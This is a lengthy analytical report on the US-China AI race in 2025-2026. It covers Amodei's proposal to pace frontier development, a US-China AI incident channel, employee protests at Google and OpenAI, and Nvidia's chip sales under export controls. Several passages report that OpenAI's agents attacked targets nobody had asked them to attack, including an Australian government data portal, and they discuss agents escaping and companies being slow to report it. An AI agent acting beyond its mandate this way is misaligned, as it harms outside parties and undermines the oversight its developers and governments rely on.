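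People who take the threat seriously can reasonably reply to the charge of self-interest that a warning can be both profitable and true. Mulliner, for example, was roughly right about Krupp's factories in 1909. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and special-forces operators, and treats the security of American laboratories as a serious problem whoever owns them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

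One test of each request is whether it would affect China. Chip controls and better protection of model weights would do so directly, so they deserve consideration even though Anthropic profits from them. Exempting OpenAI from California's safety rules can affect China only indirectly, if the exemption makes OpenAI faster and if speed is what the United States lacks. If the threat from China is real, it is a much stronger argument for measures that affect China directly than for exemptions like this one.

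### Amodei's slowdown and the American lead

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the development of more capable models, which American developers had rarely asked for while warning about China. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone.

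In the essay Shultz quotes, Amodei wrote that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian states. He warned that if they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the risks that American companies had avoided, and perhaps be able to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He wanted action against smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He predicted that these measures would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years (quoted in Sputnik, *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’*, 2026).

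Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. But if the United States' lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, a slowdown within that limit gains one year at best. To get two, the United States must either widen its lead or persuade China to slow down too, and the essay proposes to do both. The plan therefore needs the export controls, and would include them even if Anthropic had nothing to gain from them.

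However, widening the lead could make China harder to persuade. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when the teams know each other's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Chip controls widen the lead, which allows more caution, but calling a Chinese lead a "grave danger" probably raises the enmity. If the lead grew from six months to nine and the enmity also rose by half, the leader would be no more careful than before. Amodei answers, in The Indian Express's summary, that a bigger lead would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might eventually add a joint speed limit on AI that improves itself.

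Beijing dismissed the essay's invitation to cooperate. A foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering", and China Daily, a state newspaper, called the essay and the support it got from Altman and Musk "a response to Chinese competition". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Sputnik, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The combination is awkward, but states have often built weapons while negotiating limits on them. Chinese officials also want the chips, which gives them a reason to dismiss the essay.

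American critics focused on Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A leader does gain if everyone agrees to slow down together. But Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal, which is hard to explain if it served only Anthropic.

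Trump used the China argument against a rule that one AI developer wanted. He called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Developers had spent years telling Washington that any rule which slowed them would help China. Trump might well have made the argument without them, since he already saw China as a rival, but OpenAI's 2025 submission would have supplied him with most of the reasoning.

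In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused general releases of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei described. It's a larger share of any lead over Google, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay and pause are better evidence of conviction than an essay, although a company can also benefit from a reputation for caution.

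Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Congress to require safety tests and a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic had set itself a 14-day wait, and he proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead over China if a company lost all of that time, but it would probably lose less because older models could continue the work.

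The later debate also shows that the China argument determines little by itself. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei opposes a broad federal override of state laws, though OpenAI's first request in the name of beating China was for something close to that. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that big laboratories can afford many lawyers and would write the rules to keep others out. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports the opposite complaint from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI.

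### Talks between the two governments

Trump rejected the slowdown, but at a summit in Washington in late September 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Amodei applauded the channel in his second essay. The two presidents planned to develop it further at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

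In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve the talks. If Chan is right, companies make such talks harder to hold by warning of a narrow and shrinking lead, and easier by claiming a comfortable one. His view also gives some support to Amodei's hope that a wider lead would help negotiations, at least on the American side. Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

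The agreement leaves much open. Stephen Wu, an investor also quoted in The Straits Times, asked who will answer at each end and whether the text defines an incident, which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents or a market crash. In the United States, the first people to know that an agent has escaped will often work for the company that built it. OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites that year, including an Australian government data portal. Washington can warn Beijing about an accident like that only if the company finds and reports it quickly. A company that has told the government for years that China must not get ahead may not want China to hear about it.

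## Employee revolts at Google and OpenAI

Employees' threats to resign probably ended OpenAI's countries plan in 2017, when the lab had about 60 employees. The next year, staff at Google, whose parent company employed about 85,000 people, tried to stop two projects, one for the Pentagon and one for internet users in China. With these projects, Google was starting to serve both sides of the rivalry.

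### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, work that analysts had been doing by eye. Google joined in September 2017 and told few of its staff. When word spread inside the company in early 2018, employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. About 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, nearly 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen resigned.

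Managers first answered that the software only flagged images for people to review. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the contract was worth just $9 million, but internal emails obtained by The Intercept showed that sales staff expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. On 1 June 2018 Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is unusually direct evidence that the protest changed the decision.

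The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir, which won a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024. Google's employees had kept their company out of the programme, but they probably didn't slow it down much.

### Dragonfly

Google closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010, after tracing an intrusion into its systems to China. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that a team at Google had been building a new one, code-named Dragonfly, since the spring of 2017. The phone app would hide results about human rights, democracy and protest. One prototype linked each search to the user's phone number.

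About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. They asked for an ethics review that included ordinary staff. About five people resigned, including Jack Poulson, a research scientist who publicly explained his reasons. Pichai told a staff meeting that Google was not close to launching a search product in China. In October he defended the experiment and said that Google could answer more than 99% of Chinese users' queries. Hundreds of employees then signed a public letter calling on him to cancel the project.

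By then the staff had allies. Vice President Mike Pence called on Google in October to end Dragonfly, and members of Congress questioned Pichai about it in December. That month The Intercept also reported that Google's privacy staff had objected to how the Dragonfly team was using search data from a Chinese website that Google owned. The team lost access to the data, and work largely stopped. A Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project.

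Employees deserve less credit for this outcome than for the outcome of Maven. Their leaks and letters made Dragonfly a public issue, but the US government also opposed it, and Beijing had never agreed to let Google's search engine back into China.

Many Google employees objected to both projects on ethical grounds, but the two protests looked different from Washington. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then America's most senior military officer, told senators that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. Officials who already thought this could see Google's recent withdrawal from Maven as a sign that it favored China over the United States.

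### What lasted at Google

A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published Google's AI principles. The company promised not to build AI for weapons, for surveillance that broke international norms, for purposes that violated international law and human rights, or for anything else likely to cause overall harm. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

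The principles had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would comply with them. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. In December 2022 it accepted a share of the successor contract, which was worth up to $9 billion in total.

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Google said the contract did not cover highly sensitive or classified military work. Some employees campaigned against the contract from the start, and in April 2024 protesters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all, and it kept the contract.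 Pichai told staff that the workplace was not a place to debate politics.

The following month, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Instead, on 4 February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by citing a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that democracies should lead. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014.

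Google cited rivalry with China to justify dropping its pledge, which had been the employees' main written victory and had lasted less than seven years. The change was also good for business, since the Pentagon offered Google and three other developers up to $200 million each that July. Google might have dropped the pledge even without China, because Israel and other governments also wanted to buy AI for their armed forces.

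### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give money to candidates. According to Fortune (2025), it started in August 2025 with $100 million in planned spending and support from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also invests in OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one of its aims was to counter "doomer" voices who want to regulate AI before it becomes too powerful.

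Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and is trying to influence at least 48 races for Congress. Its candidates include Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who wants a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI asked the White House for something similar in March 2025, citing China. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes such a law.

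Messaging about China comes mostly from a sister organisation, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI progress as a threat to Americans' safety, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, which quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom the campaign tried to recruit. The agency running the campaign told Lorenz it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

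These videos invoke rivalry with China to appeal to voters, who can pressure Congress. TikTok viewers can't ask intelligence agencies whether a claim about China is true, as officials did with Altman's in 2017, and they may not know that the video is an advertisement.

The extent of OpenAI's responsibility for this is disputed. Lehane, its head of global affairs, advised on setting up the super PAC, and Transformer reports that people in AI policy think he picked Vlasto. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a May 2026 text message that OpenAI was one of four funders of his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company has given any money, and Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. But Brockman's money went to the super PAC, and OpenAI says he never donated to Leamer's group.

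The distinction between OpenAI and Leading the Future matters less in Washington than inside OpenAI. Dave Kasten, a policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, said that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants, because a senior OpenAI executive funds the group. A company in this position can benefit from the group's threats without taking responsibility for its methods.

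### Brockman's retreat

Brockman and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records cited by Gizmodo. They also promised the group another $25 million for 2026. Brockman defended the donations as part of OpenAI's mission. In an interview reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, he said he wanted to support politicians who backed AI even though it was unpopular.

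Some employees were uneasy about the donations in February 2026, and in May they challenged Lehane at a tense meeting. They complained mainly that the company's leaders were trying to block regulation. Leading the Future was then spending heavily against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. The San Francisco news site Mission Local puts that spending at $6 million. It also found that two OpenAI employees gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that supported Bores, and that a third gave $200,000 to another group. Bores lost his primary in June.

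On 1 June Jason Kwon showed staff a preview of a blog post about the super PAC, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an October Semafor report based on messages from Slack, the company's internal chat system. The post, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), denied that any outside political group spoke for the company. Emarat Al Youm, an Emirati newspaper that summarised the leaked messages, reports that employees had warned managers of damage to OpenAI's reputation and of losing staff to Anthropic. Managers acknowledged the damage.

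Ten days after the post, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had become a distraction for them. He wrote that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only at the end of September, when the New York Times obtained the message (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Brockman's apology is good evidence that the staff's anger affected him, but the timing leaves some doubt about whether it determined his decision about the second donation. Leading the Future had told the Times to expect that donation by the end of March, and the date passed weeks before the meeting with Lehane. Brockman also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He may have had second thoughts for several reasons, and the protest made it easier to act on them.

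Brockman held back $25 million he had promised but kept the option of giving it later. Leading the Future kept his first $25 million and had another $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It still had $31 million on hand in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Because Brockman announced nothing, politicians who feared the group could continue to expect another donation from him all summer.

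Employees may have achieved more by changing OpenAI's own lobbying. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. After staff complained, it dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too, although it and Leading the Future had run a $10 million campaign the year before for a federal override of state laws. In September OpenAI backed independent audits in California, and Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

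In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company's positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. That could explain the September statements, which followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on outside systems, but not the change in Illinois, which came before the attack. Another explanation, from sources close to the companies, is that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and want to shape it.

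### Why a threat to quit can work

Employees have leverage when losing them would cost the company more than the project is worth. If $n$ employees object, a fraction $q$ of them would leave, and each departure costs $c$, a company that considers only money should give up a project worth $V$ when

$$nqc > V$$

Suppose replacing a Google engineer costs $250,000. The table shows how many engineers would have to leave before Google lost more than the contract would bring in. The real numbers would be lower, because the table uses the contract's revenue, and only part of that is profit.

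| Contract | Revenue | Departures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, as Greene described it | $9 million | 36 |
| Maven, one year at the level sales staff hoped for | $250 million | 1,000 |
| Half of Nimbus, if Google and Amazon split it evenly | $600 million | 2,400 |

Only about a dozen people resigned over Maven, fewer than even the smallest figure. But 4,000 people had signed the petition, and Google could not know how many of them would also resign, or how many graduates would choose another employer. The Nimbus contract was much larger, and fewer people protested openly against it. Google had also laid off thousands of workers in 2023, which made it harder for those who remained to believe that the company needed them.

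At OpenAI, each departure costs far more. Curi reports that bidding wars in 2025 pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. At that level of pay, losing one researcher could cost OpenAI more than Brockman's second donation. OpenAI also stood to gain little from the donation, because lighter regulation would help Google and Meta just as much. Giving up the donation was therefore a small concession, and it is weak evidence that employees could stop something worth billions to the company.

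The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that complaints are more effective when leaving is a credible threat. Frontier researchers at OpenAI can make that threat because Anthropic would hire many of them to do similar work at a company with different politics. But Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most tend to leave first, which removes the people most likely to complain. Amodei and Clark helped to stop the countries plan while they were at OpenAI, but now that they work at Anthropic, they can't threaten to resign from OpenAI.

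Shares can discourage employees from quitting, which lowers $q$. They usually vest, or become the employee's property, over several years, and someone who quits loses whatever has not yet vested. Until 2024, OpenAI could also threaten to take back vested shares from departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. It abandoned this practice after the press exposed it. Competition for staff has made shares less of a deterrent, because a rival can replace what a researcher forfeits and companies now offer more generous vesting terms.

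Leaks give employees another kind of leverage. Most of Google's staff learned about Dragonfly from the press, and the Slack messages about Brockman reached two news organisations. By leaking, a few employees can put pressure on a company without resigning and show colleagues that others share their objections, but leaking also gives the company a reason to fire the leakers.

Research on this subject is mostly qualitative. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield argued from cases such as Maven that AI workers have unusual bargaining power because demand for them far exceeds supply. No study appears to have measured how often their threats change a decision, and successes are easier to find than complaints that managers ignored.

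### Limits to employee leverage

Staff often disagree with each other. Catherine Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a 2020 paper and found that only about a quarter had negative views of working with the Pentagon. The sample was small, but at Google, too, about 95% of the workforce did not sign the petition against Maven. A manager who knows that most employees are indifferent can wait for the rest to tire or leave.

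Share sales can make employees more or less willing to oppose their employer. OpenAI let employees sell $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Someone who has sold shares can afford to resign, or to give $200,000 to a political group that opposes the boss, while someone waiting for a stock-market flotation has good reason to avoid anything that might lower the price. Employees can also use their leverage to protect an executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. His dismissal had put at risk a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, so many of them had a financial motive as well as loyalty to him. They won within days.

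Companies can also fire employees. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. They replied in a letter that they were not the source of a press report about the security of OpenAI's latest model, and that their sudden dismissal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026), the company answered that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described and that it does not fire people for speaking up.

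Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation. A company has to protect its secrets, especially when other states want to steal them. But employees who don't know exactly what the three did will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

All of these protests were also limited because a company that gives something up can lose the business to a rival. Palantir, for example, profited from Maven after Google left. In July 2026, employees of several companies tried to avoid this problem by addressing a government together, as some Google and OpenAI staff had done earlier that year over the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic.

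thezvi reprints the full text of their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may then need to buy time, they wrote, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

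The letter came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, gives 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures, and the total later passed 1,300. The researcher Andrew Trask compared the count on the first evening with employee numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
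| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The overall share, about 4%, is close to the share of Google's staff who opposed Maven. But the 2026 signatories were far more senior, and included Amodei, Clark and three other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Sutskever, who now runs his own company, also signed. In 2017, according to the Atlantic, he had helped propose making governments compete for OpenAI's technology.

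OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within a day, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI's researchers had helped to shape it, as Axios reports. The companies' support makes this an unusual revolt. The Maven petition asked Google to give up a contract, whereas this letter requires nothing of the companies until governments agree on something. Executives would therefore sign it whether they sincerely wanted a slowdown or expected that no agreement would ever come.

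There is still a good reason to ask a government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that may all need to slow down but would each be at too great a disadvantage if they did so alone. If they agreed among themselves to delay new products, they might break antitrust law, a difficulty that Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when he signed. A government could make such an agreement legal, enforce it at home and negotiate with China about the rest. The signatories were asking states to help them out of a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Brockman's reported plan of 2017 was for OpenAI to make money from one between states.

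They disagreed about how far to go. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed under the name viemccoy opposed stopping. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wanted a plan in case a slowdown became necessary but did not know whether it would. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, complained that the wording played down the risk of human extinction. Softer wording probably attracted more signatures, but it left the US government free to support the letter without doing much.

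Altman talked with the White House that summer about tools for pacing AI, according to Axios. The dialogue Trump and Xi agreed to in September covers some of the same topics, but Trump was also attacking efforts to slow AI down, so there is little reason to think the letter persuaded him.

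## Nvidia and Manus between Washington and Beijing

Most of the companies whose employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" buy chips from Nvidia, and their Chinese competitors buy the Nvidia chips that the US and Chinese governments allow. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Since 2022 Nvidia has tried to sell to both countries within American law, first by designing weaker chips for China and later by agreeing to give the US government part of the revenue from its sales there.

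### Chips designed to stay under the limits

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its best data-centre chips, the A100 and the new H100, in China. Nvidia warned investors that this put about $400 million of sales at risk in that quarter. On 7 October the Commerce Department extended the requirement to all chips that passed two thresholds, one for how fast a chip calculates and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Both speeds matter for training a large model, because thousands of chips have to work on it together.

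By November Nvidia had the A800 ready for China. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it below the second threshold. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in 2023. DeepSeek later reported that it had used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model it built R1 on. Chips that complied with the controls therefore helped produce R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025.

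In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange threshold and tightened the limits on calculating power, which brought both redesigned chips under the controls. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if chipmakers redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia still designed another chip, the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but more memory and faster access to it. This made it poor for training models but good for running them.

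Nvidia's intent is easier to establish than OpenAI's in 2017, because the company openly designed these chips to comply with the rules and keep its Chinese customers. The strategy worked for a while. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China doubled in the year to January 2025.

### From a ban to a share of the revenue

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reported concern that the chip's fast connections could make it useful in supercomputers. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Customers outside China could buy better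 chips, and according to Fortune (2025), selling them the H20 at a large discount might have reduced sales of those chips.

Officials had restricted the H20 as a security risk in April, but in July, after Huang had met Trump, the government promised to grant licences for it. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described the H20 as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets.

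In August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had asked for 20%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the end of August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. Capital Brief reports that Nvidia warned investors the demand could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors who did not have to pay. Kress had thought Nvidia might sell $2–5 billion of H20s in the following quarter, but *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report, puts total sales under the H20 licences at about $60 million, of which 15% would be $9 million.

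In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, Trump went further and said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. This chip computes more than six times as fast as the H20 but is two generations behind Nvidia's newest. Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, officials review each application individually instead of refusing by default. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers have bought, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

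The inspection also solved a legal problem for the government by letting it take a share of sales to China without taxing exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to enter the United States for testing, and Nvidia pays a 25% import tariff when they enter.

In the auction model of Jehiel and colleagues, a state that fears its rival's purchase pays the seller not to sell. The United States could forbid the sale, so it didn't need to pay and instead charged the seller for permission. The payment doesn't make the chips safer in Chinese hands. Charging it makes sense if officials think a quarter of the price outweighs the danger, but then the complete ban of the previous years was probably too strict. Alternatively, Washington may have granted permission, which Nvidia wanted anyway, in exchange for something else in the trade talks.

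### Beijing limits the same chips

After Washington released the chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back door. Lutnick had made matters worse two weeks before the summons by saying on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In November, Kress told analysts that large orders had never arrived, and she blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition.

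Beijing also had older leverage over Nvidia. In 2020, China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking firm, on condition that Nvidia kept supplying China on fair terms. In September 2025, during US-Chinese trade talks in Madrid, China's antitrust regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Game Industry Library (2026), summarising Nvidia's annual report, explains that the regulator objected to Nvidia's compliance with American export controls, which required it to sell degraded products in China. Nvidia could therefore break its Chinese obligations by obeying American law. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Beijing wanted leverage in the talks.

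The H200 met similar resistance. In August, Nvidia (2026) reported that China had restricted sales that Washington had licensed, and that it had taken another charge of $0.4 billion for H200 stock and orders. H200 shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue that quarter. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model). China would then use Nvidia's chips for the work its own chips do worst and keep as much of the remaining market as possible for Chinese suppliers.

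Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper-generation data-centre chips, which include the H200, then rose sharply to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

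Huang had resigned on 12 November over what the company called personal behaviour inconsistent with its code of conduct. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the US government was investigating whether a woman he had had an affair with had aided China's spy agency. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad. The next day Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. Members of Congress from both parties were also pressing the company over Chinese access to its chips.

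Nvidia may equally have sold as many chips as Beijing would accept. If an H200 sells for $25,000, the $2.4 billion comes to 96,000 chips. Adding the previous quarter's sales, which were below $0.9 billion, gives up to about 130,000, not far from the reported limit of fewer than 200,000. CNA also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same price, those chips would be worth $15 billion, more than four times the licensed sales Nvidia had reported for the two quarters. Either the figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high, or most of the chips came from other sellers or from sales Nvidia had not yet recorded.

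ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export controls. At list prices, the orders would be worth more than $35 billion, which is more than Nvidia has ever earned from Chinese customers in a year. But the orders could fall through. In September 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to stop buying an earlier card in the same series.

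### Would selling more chips hold back Huawei?

Huang argued for years that the controls would not achieve their purpose. A ban on Nvidia sends customers who would otherwise have bought American chips to Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, and their money pays for better Huawei chips. Developers also write software for the chips they have, and much of Nvidia's advantage lies in CUDA, the programming platform most of them know. Huang has said about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they learn to build on Huawei's platform, the free models they publish will run best on Huawei's chips, and customers in other countries will have a reason to buy those chips too.

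Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, concluded that the world should build on American technology and that Nvidia should therefore sell in China. He presented Huawei to Washington as a threat and Nvidia's sales as the remedy, using the rivalry to argue for supplying both sides.

People who favour controls, Anthropic among them, reply that Beijing had decided to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial plan the next year. Supporters of controls also doubt that Huawei lacks customers. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If that was right, Huawei was short of manufacturing capacity, which the United States and its allies restrict by controlling exports of chipmaking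 machines. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave the case for controls some support in 2024 when he said that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether Nvidia chips sold in China replace Huawei chips or add to them. Suppose Nvidia sells China 100,000 chips, each of which does the work of two Huawei chips. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, all 100,000 add to China's computing power and Huawei loses no sales. If each Nvidia chip instead replaces two Huawei chips, China's computing power stays the same and Huawei loses 200,000 sales. Huang's argument depends on something close to full replacement, at least over several years, while the case for controls depends on something close to none.

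Prices in late 2026 support the first view. CNA reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would not pay that for an ageing chip if they could get enough good Chinese ones. But the high prices may support Huang's view in the longer term, because a severe shortage encourages investors to build Chinese chip factories.

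The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. If the finding holds up, Chinese developers have got round the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and some of the best still build on Nvidia's platform four years after the controls began, contrary to what Huang feared. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", so renting had evidently been useful.

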